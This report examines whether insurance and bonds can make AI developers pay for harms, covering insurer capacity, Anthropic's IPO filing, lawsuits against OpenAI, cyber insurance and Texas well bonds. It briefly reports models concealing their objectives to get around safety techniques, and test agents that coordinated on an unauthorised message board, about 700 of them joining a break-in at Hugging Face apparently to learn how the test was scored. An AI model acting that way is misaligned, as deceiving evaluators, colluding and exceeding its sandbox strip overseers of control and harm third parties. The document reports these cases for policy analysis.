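Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said that insurers lack "enough capacity" for companies that provide AI models. Capacity is the amount that insurers are able and willing to put at risk. He explained, according to Asianet Newsable, that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Insurers of deployers also fear many claims at once, because the premiums of unaffected customers could not cover them. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that insurers worry about "nuclear verdicts"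 too, meaning damages of unprecedented size against young technology firms.

OpenAI had therefore considered self-insuring by setting aside some of its investors' money. It had also discussed creating a captive insurer, which implies that it did not yet have one for these risks. It is not known whether OpenAI has since created one or bought more cover.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must describe the main risks to investors in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), became public on October 26. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for such an incident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human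 extinction*, quotes a broader warning that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to pay for a catastrophe.

Anthropic doubts insurers' expertise as well as their capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). That doubt is reasonable, because Anthropic is not sure of its own expertise. It tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they pursue the aims it intended. The models also do a growing share of its research, including its safety research. An underwriter who relied on Anthropic's test results would inherit any errors in them.

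Companies list remote risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders cannot later complain that they weren't warned, and a statement that insurers "may" lack capacity is not an estimate. But Aon's head of cyber risk had said much the same a year earlier, from the insurers' side of the market.

*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over its use of pirated books to train its models. A federal judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. EconoFact notes that nobody outside the companies knows how Anthropic and its insurers are splitting the cost. Anthropic is paying in instalments, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a report by the authors' lawyers that dates the first payment, of $450 million, to August 2026.

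The same settlement also shows how quickly a developer can outgrow the need for insurance. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion, less than the $1.5 billion it was about to owe the authors. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was $16.3 billion, or about $1.5 billion every seventeen days, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026).

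Sellers reports that Anthropic has given indemnities without an upper limit, which are promises to cover claims that third parties bring against its customers. Developers usually cap what they owe customers, but CSIS found that they make an exception for intellectual property, so the unlimited indemnities probably concern copyright and patents. If a court ruled that a model's output infringed copyright, thousands of customers could claim under these indemnities at once. Any insurance would pay only up to its policy limit, and Anthropic would owe the rest.

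### Captives at the largest technology companies

Trout's 2026 essay on insurance markets names Google and Microsoft as users of captives, but it does not establish that either captive covers harm from AI models. Companies use captives to insure against damaged buildings, injured staff and much else, and they seldom publish the terms. Meta's arrangements are even less clear.

The terms would matter for safety mainly if one of these captives bought reinsurance against AI claims, because an outside insurer would then bear some of the losses. But a company with assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars can pay ordinary claims without reinsurance and may prefer to keep the risk, as the oil company BP did.

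### The claims OpenAI faces

When the Financial Times reported on OpenAI's insurance cover, the New York Times and several authors were suing the company for copyright infringement. The parents of a 16-year-old who had taken his own life after conversations with ChatGPT were suing it too.

In June, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation by Group of State Attorneys General, Source Says* (2026) reported that a coalition of states had opened a broad investigation of OpenAI. In October, eight states, with attorneys general from both parties, sued the company over harms they attribute to ChatGPT (Jones, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Harms Children*, 2026). They accuse OpenAI of presenting the chatbot as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI responds that it has industry-leading protections for young users (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling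 Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

The July break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about how OpenAI scored the test.

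In November California sued OpenAI over this attack and others, accusing it of developing a dangerous product without adequate safeguards (Jones, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies*). Hugging Face itself requested computing power worth $100 million, a third of OpenAI's reported insurance cover. OpenAI could pay the $100 million several times over, but a similar accident at a hospital or a bank could have cost far more.

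*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking to Halt Frontier AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes another case from November that money would not settle, in which several nonprofits ask a court to block further frontier development by five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A liability insurer might pay for the legal defense, but it would not normally cover the profits a company loses by obeying the court. For a frontier developer, those lost profits would be by far the larger cost.

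### Which policies would pay

Developers are probably better insured against small accidents than their disputes with insurers suggest. Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies held by developers or their customers to pay for most AI losses seen so far, including those from hallucinations and copyright violations. Most of this is silent cover, which an insurer can dispute, but courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour. Trout's assessment dates from 2025, and insurers have filed many AI exclusions since.

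A copyright claim fits most naturally under technology errors and omissions insurance, a form of professional liability cover. This insurance mostly pays when a product fails a customer, for instance when an AI agent writes faulty code or makes a payment it should not have made. Some policies also cover intellectual property claims. Whichever policies Anthropic claimed on for its settlement with the authors, they did not cover all of it.

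A death might fall under general liability insurance, which covers bodily injury. Trout gives the example of an AI agent built into a physical product that hurts someone. Harm from a conversation is less clearly covered, and an insurer that has adopted ISO's new exclusion for generative AI would refuse the claim. The states' lawsuits are even harder to insure because states usually seek civil penalties and orders to change the product, and many policies cover neither.

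No standard policy fits the Hugging Face break-in well. Cyber insurance mainly covers attacks on the policyholder's own systems, but OpenAI's agents attacked another company's. Trout thinks some cyber policies might pay if a developer's negligently built agent opened a security hole or made a data breach worse, but calls this unusual. Errors and omissions insurance mainly covers work for customers, and Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. General liability insurance covers damage to physical property, which in standard policies does not include data. The special policy for emerging AI risks might have been written with such events in mind, but its terms are not public, and OpenAI may no longer have held it in July.

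Coverage is clearer for catastrophes. Trout considers it all but guaranteed that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If criminals used a model to shut down a power grid, the developer's insurer could cite such an exclusion to deny the claim.

Per-claim limits reduce the cover further. Trout gives the example of a technology company whose policy pays at most $5 million for any one claim. A data breach at the company affects 100,000 people, who file 50 lawsuits. The insurer pays $5 million in total, or $100,000 per lawsuit, because all 50 arise from one error and so count as one claim. An insurer could likewise argue that a defective model is one error, however many people it harms.

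### Whether the developers could pay $20 billion

Trout tests whether frontier developers are judgment-proof by asking whether they could pay $20 billion in damages. Trout takes that figure as the most that commercial insurers could provide, not as a forecast of harm. The largest property and liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, pay in the low billions, and a company that combines several might get coverage in the low tens of billions.

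This may look low, since American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, meaning assets beyond what they expect to owe. But the same surplus stands behind every home, car and business they insure. Trout estimates their total promises by dividing annual premiums by the average price of cover:

$0.9 trillion ÷ 0.03 = $30 trillion, or $0.9 trillion ÷ 0.02 = $45 trillion.

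Insurers have thus promised between $27 and $41 for each dollar of surplus. They can do this safely because the claims do not all arrive at once. A single payment of $20 billion would use up almost 2 percent of the industry's surplus, before insurers paid for any other disaster that year.

On the 2025 figures that Trout used, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed the test easily. Each had revenue and net assets in the hundreds of billions. Most start-ups failed it. Cohere had annual revenue of about $100 million, and Mistral had about $30 million and was worth about $6 billion. The start-ups' wealth was mainly algorithms, reputation and skilled staff. Creditors can't sell staff, and in California, where non-compete agreements are void, staff can leave for a rival immediately.

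Trout thought Anthropic, which had revenue of around $2 billion a year and a value of around $60 billion, could survive a $20 billion judgment only if investors gave it more money. That conclusion no longer holds. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion on November 18. Anthropic had planned to sell about 801 million new shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets Preliminary $70-to-$78 IPO Range, Targets $1.02 Trillion Valuation* (2026). At $83 each, those shares would raise about $66 billion before fees, and a $20 billion judgment would take 30 percent of that. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that companies in the AI chip supply chain were to invest $26 billion alongside the offering.

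A $20 billion judgment would hurt Anthropic's plans but would not bankrupt it, despite its net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Of that loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the recorded cost of those notes rose with the company's value. Its operating loss was $693 million. Anthropic also needs cash for computing and infrastructure, on which it spent $8.9 billion in those six months.

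OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, so outsiders know less about its finances. It was valued at $300 billion in March 2025. Its revenue for that year was expected to be $13 billion, and projections at the time implied a loss of as much as $14 billion in 2026. Trout doubted that OpenAI had $20 billion in cash and could not say whether its investors would respond to such a judgment by putting in more money or by trying to get out. OpenAI had raised $60 billion by October 2025, which makes a rescue more plausible, though it will have spent part of the money. Trout treated Elon Musk's xAI as a special case because of Musk's fortune. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026.

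### Why market value may not be there to pay

A company's market value is mostly an estimate of its future profits, which it cannot use to pay a court judgment. To turn that value into cash, it has to borrow or sell new shares. This would be harder after a disaster, because customers might have left, regulators might have stopped it from releasing models, and more lawsuits might be coming. New investors would know that their money would go to the victims first, and would refuse to invest if they thought the remaining business was worth less than its debts.

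If Anthropic owed a judgment of $20 billion, its value would have to fall by almost 99 percent before its debts exceeded its worth. A fall of two thirds would be enough if it owed $500 billion, and a fall of one third if it owed $1 trillion. Anthropic's expected valuation fell by nearly a third in the autumn of 2026 without any disaster. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, notes that people had talked of $2 trillion only weeks earlier. Trout also expects that an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, so a ruined developer's rivals might not be able to afford to buy it.

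Losing market value in an accident limits what a developer can pay victims more than it weakens the developer's incentive to prevent the accident. Suppose an accident destroys 95 percent of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion. The victims can collect at most the remaining $75 billion, but the shareholders lose all $1.5 trillion, which gives them a strong reason to pay for safety beforehand. This fits Trout's view that being judgment-proof is not the main problem with the largest developers' incentives. The race for market share matters more, as does the tendency of young firms with confident founders to underrate rare disasters and so spend too little on preventing them.

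### How much an insurer could usefully add

A developer can pay smaller losses itself. If a loss exceeds what the developer can pay, an insurer can pay the next part, up to about $20 billion. The rest falls on the victims, or on a government that decides to help them.

Insurance adds money for victims only if it covers what the developer could not pay itself. If Anthropic insured the first $20 billion of its losses, victims would receive the same amount as without insurance, because the insurer would be paying what Anthropic could have paid. Anthropic would also have less reason to prevent those losses. The table shows, for companies of different sizes, how much more victims could collect if a policy began paying where the company's own ability to pay ended.

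| Developer | Most it could pay alone ($ billions) | Insurance on top ($ billions) | Increase in what victims can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $1.5 trillion, value intact | 1,500 | 20 | 1.3% |
| Same company after losing 95% of its value | 75 | 20 | 27% |
| Worth $6 billion | 6 | 20 | 333% |
| Worth $1 billion, with the largest possible policy | 1 | 20 | 2,000% |
| Worth $1 billion, with a policy it might afford | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

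The first row overstates what the developer could pay, because no company could raise its full market value in cash. On that assumption, only a disaster that did more than a trillion dollars of damage would exhaust the developer's funds, and an insurer's $20 billion would cover a small part of the shortfall. The second row is more realistic, and in that case insurance would noticeably help victims. But Anthropic's shareholders would already have lost their whole investment and would not gain from the payout, so, as in Shavell's model, they have no reason to buy such a policy voluntarily.

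Insurance could play a much larger role at smaller developers. Trout expects insurers to reliably correct the incentives of frontier firms that are too poor to pay for a catastrophe, but price limits how much coverage these firms can buy. At the average rate in Trout's calculation, 2 to 3 percent of the sum insured, a $20 billion policy would cost $400 million to $600 million a year, about half the value of a $1 billion company. A $500 million policy would cost $10 million to $15 million a year. A firm with Cohere's 2025 revenue could afford that by spending 10 to 15 percent of it on the premium, though an insurer might charge far more than the average rate for a risk it does not understand. These companies also tend to train less capable models, so insurers could contribute most at the developers least likely to cause the worst disasters.

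An insurer may be useful for more than the money it pays out. An insurer with $5 billion at risk would examine Anthropic thoroughly, even if $5 billion meant little to Anthropic. The insurer's engineers might find a fault that the company's own staff had missed or hurried managers had dismissed. Fixing it would prevent losses, including those too large for any insurer to pay. Trout's case for insuring the richest developers depends on this benefit, because insurance would do little to help them pay for the very largest disasters.

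An insurer has little power over the release decisions of a rich developer that can easily do without its policy. Suppose the insurer makes its $5 billion of cover conditional on a three-month delay to a new model. Anthropic would compare the cost of the delay with the cost of going without cover equal to a third of one percent of its market value, and would probably go without. Anthropic tells investors that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if its tests show a need, and that this could harm its competitive position, but the company makes that decision itself.

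### What insurers can learn from ordinary policies

Even the largest developers cannot avoid insurers altogether. Like small vendors, they need proof of insurance to win large customers. Trout describes general liability and cyber policies as practically a prerequisite for such sales. Anthropic also buys insurance for its directors, and the price is rising. Underwriters can ask questions at each application or renewal, and since July 2026 any cyber underwriter has had good reason to ask OpenAI how it contains its agents during tests.

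An ordinary policy can also give the insurer more influence than its limit suggests. A developer that lost a $10 million policy could easily pay $10 million in claims itself, but it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions because it could no longer prove that it was insured. In practice, though, the insurer rarely has to choose between accepting dangerous work and refusing the customer, because it can exclude claims that arise from testing frontier models and renew the rest of the policy. The developer then still has a valid certificate to show its customers, and the insurer has no reason to ask about the tests again.

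## Cyber insurance as a test of insurers' oversight

Companies have bought cyber insurance for about twenty years, mostly by choice, so its record shows how well insurers oversee customers they already have. The market grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. People who learned of a theft could sue, and insurers began to cover the legal bills and settlements. Policies later covered other attacks, including ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

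In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would spread good security as fire insurers had spread sprinklers. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurers never did so and that AI insurance will fail for the same reasons. Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham had already criticised regulation by insurance.

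### How insurers judge a company's security

An applicant for cyber insurance fills in a long questionnaire about whether it encrypts its data, how fast it fixes known flaws, and whether it uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. An insurer may refuse a company that lacks one of these controls. But a truthful "yes" can mislead, because a company that uses MFA may have forgotten to add it to a few old accounts, and an attacker needs only one of them to get in. Adriko and Nurse (2024) found in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice* that the forms leave out much of what security standards recommend, especially on governance and recovery from an attack.

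Insurers can also scan an applicant's systems over the internet for outdated software or badly protected remote access. A scan doesn't depend on the applicant's honesty, but it reaches only internet-facing machines, such as web and mail servers. According to Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, an insurer therefore chooses between good data about part of the network and poor data about all of it.

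After a breach, the customer turns to the insurer's panel, a list of approved lawyers and technical investigators. A lawyer usually takes charge and hires the investigators.

Most insurers base the premium on revenue and industry. This is a sensible way to stay solvent, because bigger companies have more claims. In one study that Woods and Seymour reviewed, revenue was the best predictor of a claim. But improving security doesn't change a company's revenue, so the company gets little or no discount for it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that brokers and customers press insurers to keep their checks light, and an insurer that insists on a thorough inspection may lose the sale.

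### Stricter terms after ransomware

Ransomware attacks became more frequent and more costly from 2019, and insurers had not expected the claims. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums and became much stricter about whom they would cover. The broker Marsh identified 12 controls, among them multi-factor authentication, tested backups and staff training, and insurers were more likely to refuse a company that fell short on any of them.

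Insurers had known about MFA for years. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread it much earlier, and reduced ransomware losses, if competition for customers had not weakened their bargaining position. The new rules also relied heavily on guesswork. One underwriter said the overhaul of the company's ransomware rules came "from my understanding and not from real data".

Trout attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 mostly to the pandemic, when staff worked from home on poorly protected computers, and notes that insurers' loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) later returned to normal. The pandemic probably added to the losses, but ransomware was already rising in 2019. The return to normal does not show that the new controls worked, because doubling premiums halves the loss ratio even if claims stay the same.

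### Whether the required controls prevent claims

The most direct evidence comes from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, which matched companies' questionnaire answers with American claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each security control, the analysts divided the share of companies without it that had an incident by the share of companies with it that did. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have had an incident.

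| Control | Ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% |
| Limits on administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Repair of high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Practice phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |

Companies that used MFA for remote access, administrator accounts and critical data had a ratio of 1.44. Insurers had been asking for MFA more insistently than for hardening.

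The hardening figure is uncertain because so few companies lacked hardening. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 companies, 960 would have hardening and 40 would not. If 2 percent of the 960 had an incident, a ratio of 5.58 would mean that only four or five of the 40 had one. If by chance only two of the 40 had one, the ratio would be about 2.5.

Selection is a bigger problem. A company that hardens its systems probably also has a larger security team and better backups, and the analysts tested each control without adjusting for the others. Woods and Seymour cite another study in which 69 percent of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without. MFA doesn't restore locked files, so it was probably a sign of a better-run company. Selection can also hide a benefit. In Marsh's data, companies that required MFA for administrator accounts had slightly more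 incidents than those that didn't, perhaps because companies that expect attacks are more likely to adopt it.

Woods and Seymour, who both had ties to the cyber insurer Coalition, reviewed 18 studies and found the most consistent support for reducing the number of systems exposed to attack and for fixing flaws quickly. Multi-factor authentication stopped 99 percent of attempts to take over individual Microsoft accounts, but did far less for whole organisations in Marsh's data. Woods and Seymour argue that this is because how a company applies a control matters more than whether it has one, and they doubt that mandating specific controls would reduce risk much. In a survey of Israeli firms, 80 percent of those without six basic controls reported an attack in the past year, compared with 42 percent of those with them. The firms themselves reported both their controls and the attacks.

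By 2025 many more companies had the basic controls, and Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that safe companies now differ from unsafe ones in how well they deploy them. Marsh McLennan (2025) found that companies that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to have a serious incident. Incident planning is one of the areas Adriko and Nurse found underrepresented on insurers' forms.

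This evidence makes it likely that some of the controls insurers demand prevent attacks. It is weaker evidence that insurers caused companies to adopt those controls, because companies might have adopted them anyway after seeing ransomware cripple their competitors. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would compare similar companies whose insurers began requiring a control at different times, with uninsured companies as a baseline.

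### Lawyers and unwritten reports

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents. Legal privilege protects a client's confidential communications with a lawyer, and a related rule protects material prepared for expected litigation. If a lawyer hires the investigators after a breach, the company can argue that their findings are protected too, but judges sometimes reject this argument. After a court refused in 2020 to protect a report on a breach at the bank Capital One, many lawyers decided it was safer to have no report.

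Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. About half of the 23 lawyers said that they normally tell investigators not to write a final report. One investigator estimated that lawyers wanted one in under 5 percent of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements either, and kept the findings from most of the client's staff. The people who had to repair the network might never learn exactly how the attacker got in. (Interviews can't establish how common each practice is, though the lawyers came from most of the firms that dominate insurers' panels.)

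Insurers almost never receive written findings from an investigation. Instead, a lawyer usually answers their factual questions by phone. One broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but refused to hand over copies or allow photographs. As a result, an insurer may pay for an investigation and still not know which control failed.

Insurers mostly accept this, partly because they would have to pay if a report helped someone win a lawsuit. Suppose a written report would add $200,000 to an insurer's expected legal costs, but its lessons would prevent $1 million of losses across the market. An insurer with a tenth of the market would save at most $100,000 on claims, so it is better off without the report. Society is worse off without it, because the $1 million is real damage, while most of the $200,000 would have gone from the insurer to the victims. An insurer gains as much from avoiding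 a dollar of compensation as from preventing a dollar of harm, and avoiding compensation is often easier.

The lawyers' caution may not save much money. Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and ransomware often costs more in lost business than in legal fees. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that lawyers emphasize privilege partly because it keeps them in charge.

Insurers could demand more. One foreign insurer refused to pay until it saw the report, and another had drafted a policy that required customers to share all such reports. Payment card companies already require an independent investigation when thieves steal card data, and they see the results. Malpractice insurers worked with American anaesthetists to analyse confidential claims files and spread safer practices. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues regard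 the project as a major cause. In 2021, large cyber insurers set up a company to pool their data, but they can share a report only if someone has written one.

### NotPetya and the war exclusions

In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Trout puts the insured losses at $3 billion and argues that insurers had priced such events well, because American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums that year. But some of the largest claims were made under other kinds of policies. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, which would not appear in the cyber figures.

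Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts. Courts in New Jersey ruled that the exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack on a company far from any battlefield, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. Lloyd's had already told its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies starting in March 2023. Many cyber insurers also exclude attacks on critical infrastructure and limit how much cover they sell.

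An insurer that excludes state-backed attacks has less to gain from preventing them. Some oversight remains, because the repairs and backups that protect a company against criminals also help against state-backed attackers. The exclusion does more harm to victims than to oversight, because victims may have to argue with their insurer over which government was behind an attack.

The way cyber losses are distributed makes insurers wary of the largest ones. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an event ten times larger is five to seven times less likely. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 1.4 to 2 times as much expected loss as the one before (10 ÷ 7 to 10 ÷ 5). If that pattern continues, most of the expected loss comes from events that no insurer has yet seen, and insurers can learn little about it from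 a run of profitable years.

They estimate that an event that happens about once in 206 years would cause $100 billion to $250 billion in losses, which they call catastrophic but not extraordinary by the standards of other insurance. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers 1 to 10 percent of cyber losses, so insurers would pay $1 billion to $25 billion if the same proportion held in a catastrophe. Insurers have nonetheless asked the US government to share the largest losses.

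### Large and small customers

A small company usually uses a lawyer from its insurer's panel, at $300 to $500 an hour. Some panel firms, known in the business as "breach mills", handle thousands of breaches a year by a fixed routine with little documentation. Large companies more often hire elite firms at around $1,500 an hour. They are also more likely to get a written report, which investigators say only the most sophisticated clients now ask for.

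The insurer may not see that report. Lawyers with their own clients can resist an insurer's requests more easily than lawyers who get their cases from insurers. One lawyer said that insurers asked for reports on claims worth millions but not on smaller ones. Insurers thus seek reports mainly from the customers best able to refuse.

A large company can also insure some of its cyber risk through a captive, an insurer that it owns. When outside insurers raise their prices or demand new controls, the company can keep more of the risk itself and buy cover only for the largest losses. Its captive might learn more than an outside insurer could, since the company's lawyers have less reason to hide findings from it, but those lessons stay within the company.

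### What carries over to AI

Several of the cyber insurers' difficulties apply to AI with little change. Companies hide their failures, insurers lose customers by asking too much, and thousands of businesses depend on the same few suppliers. The evidence on MFA suggests that an insurer will learn little by asking whether a company has "human oversight" or "output filters". Repeated tests of the AI agent itself, like those required for AIUC's cover, come closer to measuring how well a safeguard works.

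Unlike cyberattacks, many AI failures are accidents. A chatbot that invents a refund policy isn't adapting to insurers' rules as a hacker would, so past errors may predict future ones better than past hacks do, at least until the next model arrives. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can handle narrow performance guarantees, and they expect self-driving car crashes to yield good data because they are frequent and hard to hide. They are much more doubtful about agents and general-purpose models.

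Trout and colleagues expect companies to share AI incident data more readily, because a hallucination rate neither helps hackers nor exposes anyone's personal details. This addresses only part of the problem, because the lawyers in the privilege study feared plaintiffs more than hackers, and a record of a chatbot's dangerous advice would be very useful to a plaintiff.

The difficulty would be greatest for an insurer of frontier developers. American cyber insurers close tens of thousands of claims a year and still struggle to tell which controls work. An insurer covering AI catastrophes would have only a few customers and, with luck, no claims. It would have to learn from near misses, such as a model that escaped a test and did little damage. But a developer's lawyers would have strong reasons to avoid documenting those investigations.

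## Texas oil drillers after bonds became compulsory

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator has to plug it, or methane and polluted water may escape. Plugging earns the operator nothing, so a firm with few assets may prefer to go bankrupt and leave the state with the unplugged well, known as an orphan well. In 2001 Texas passed a law that made every producer prove in advance that some money would be available for the clean-up.

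### How a surety bond works

Most producers can meet such a law with a surety bond, in which a third party (the surety, often an insurance company) promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the producer fails to meet its obligations. The producer pays the surety a yearly premium. If the producer disappears without plugging its wells, the state collects from the surety, which can then pursue the producer for the money. Unlike a liability insurer, which expects to bear its customers' losses, a surety expects its customers to pay it back, so it has to judge whether they could. It can turn down a weak applicant or ask for collateral. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that premiums in Texas depended on a driller's ability to cover environmental costs and on its safety record.

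McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III* explains that Texas also accepts cash or a bank's letter of credit instead of a bond, and that an operator that provides none of the three gets no permit. The law set the amounts in 1991. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, lists them as $2 per foot of depth for a single well, $25,000 for a firm with up to ten wells, and $250,000 for some firms with more than a hundred.

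Suppose a driller has assets of $10,000 and four wells that cost $5,600 each to plug, roughly the Texas average at the time. Plugging all four would cost $22,400, but abandoning them would cost at most $10,000, so the driller abandons them. Now suppose a surety will issue the $25,000 bond only if the owner first hands over the full amount as collateral. Abandoning the wells would forfeit the collateral, which is more than plugging costs, so the driller plugs them. An owner who cannot raise the $25,000 has to leave the business. A driller with $10 million would have had to plug its wells anyway, and if a surety charged it 2 percent for the bond, its costs would rise by $500 a year.

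### What happened in Texas

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measures the law's effects using chance differences in when firms had to comply. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, assigns each operator a month in which to renew its licence every year. Operators needed a bond from their first renewal in or after March 2002, so a firm with a March date needed one eleven months before a similar firm with a February date. This let Boomhower compare the output of bonded and unbonded firms in the same month, when both faced the same oil price, and look for a jump in the number of firms leaving the industry as the rule took effect. Boomhower also used Louisiana's producers as a comparison.

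The share of firms leaving at renewal rose from about 10 to about 16 percent. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* breaks the change down by size, treating companies with related owners as one firm. The last two columns of the table show how many orphan wells departing firms left per lease (a tract with one or more wells) they had operated.

| Firms by size | Exit rate before | Change in exit rate | Orphan wells per lease before | Change in orphan wells per lease |
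|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 20.8% | +9.8 points | 0.142 | −0.088 |
| Second fifth | 15.8% | +10.9 points | 0.086 | −0.059 |
| Middle fifth | 9.0% | +5.4 points | 0.061 | −0.050 |
| Fourth fifth | 5.3% | +3.6 points | 0.051 | −0.005 |
| Largest fifth | 4.3% | +1.4 points | 0.021 | −0.016 |

Neither change for the largest fifth of operators is distinguishable from chance. A firm needed only about $1 million in annual revenue to be in that group. The smallest fifth had revenue below about $27,000 a year, so a $25,000 bond could equal a year's sales.

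Some of the firms that left in 2002 would probably have left soon anyway, so the rule may have brought forward some closures as well as causing new ones. Among firms that were already producing before 1997, the exit rate reached 14.9 percent in the year the rule took effect, then fell to 5.5 percent, lower than in any of the four years before the rule.

The smallest four-fifths of firms cut their output by about 5 percent when they became bonded. Most of the lost output moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Among the more productive leases run by the smallest three-fifths of firms, 12.8 percent changed operator that year, compared with 3.9 percent in adjacent years. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks that production may have been doing more harm than good.

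Before the rule, departing firms orphaned a total of about 16 wells a month. Afterwards, they orphaned about 3. Boomhower estimates that an orphan well does roughly $120,000 of damage, nearly all of it from the risk of groundwater pollution, though the estimate depends on many strong assumptions. By that estimate, 13 fewer orphan wells a month means about $19 million less damage a year.

Producers also became more careful while they were still operating. Violations of the rules on protecting water and plugging idle wells fell by about 25 percent overall and by 33 percent among the smallest four-fifths of firms, with no meaningful change among large ones. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69 percent, or by 51 percent when Boomhower used Louisiana as the comparison. The blowout result is the least secure. Half the blowout records lacked the permit number needed to link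 them reliably to a firm, so Boomhower could not split the fall by firm size. Boomhower also dated the change in violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before any firm needed a bond under it. Drillers may have been improving their track records before applying to a surety, but the staggered renewal dates provide no way to confirm that.

### Bonds that are too small

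A firm with ten wells could meet Texas's requirement with a bond of $2,500 per well, but the Sierra Club puts the average cost of plugging a well in later years at $23,000. This shortfall is typical: Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, found that bonds fell short of the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of 13 states. The Texas bonds still had a large effect, probably because sureties turned away or discouraged the worst operators and even a small bond was a lot of money to the smallest firms.

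When a bond covers only a tenth of the cost of plugging a well, the owner still has a reason to pass the well to someone who will never pay the rest. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. Low-value wells changed hands most often and tended to go to smaller firms. The NBER's summary of the paper, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Some of the transfers can be explained by small firms with low costs being able to run poor wells profitably, but this does not explain why wells that had already stopped producing stayed unplugged.

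Keeping bonds large enough is also a political problem. The federal government raised its minimum bonds for wells on public land in 2024, after leaving them unchanged for more than 60 years. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a budget watchdog, warns that a rule proposed in June 2026 could reverse the increase.

### Hazardous work in small companies

Selling an old well is one case of a wider pattern that *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) described among firms whose workers fell ill years after exposure to a hazard. The delay gives a large company time to avoid liability. It can stop doing the hazardous task itself and buy the product or service from a small company, which may have few assets or no longer exist when the workers sue.

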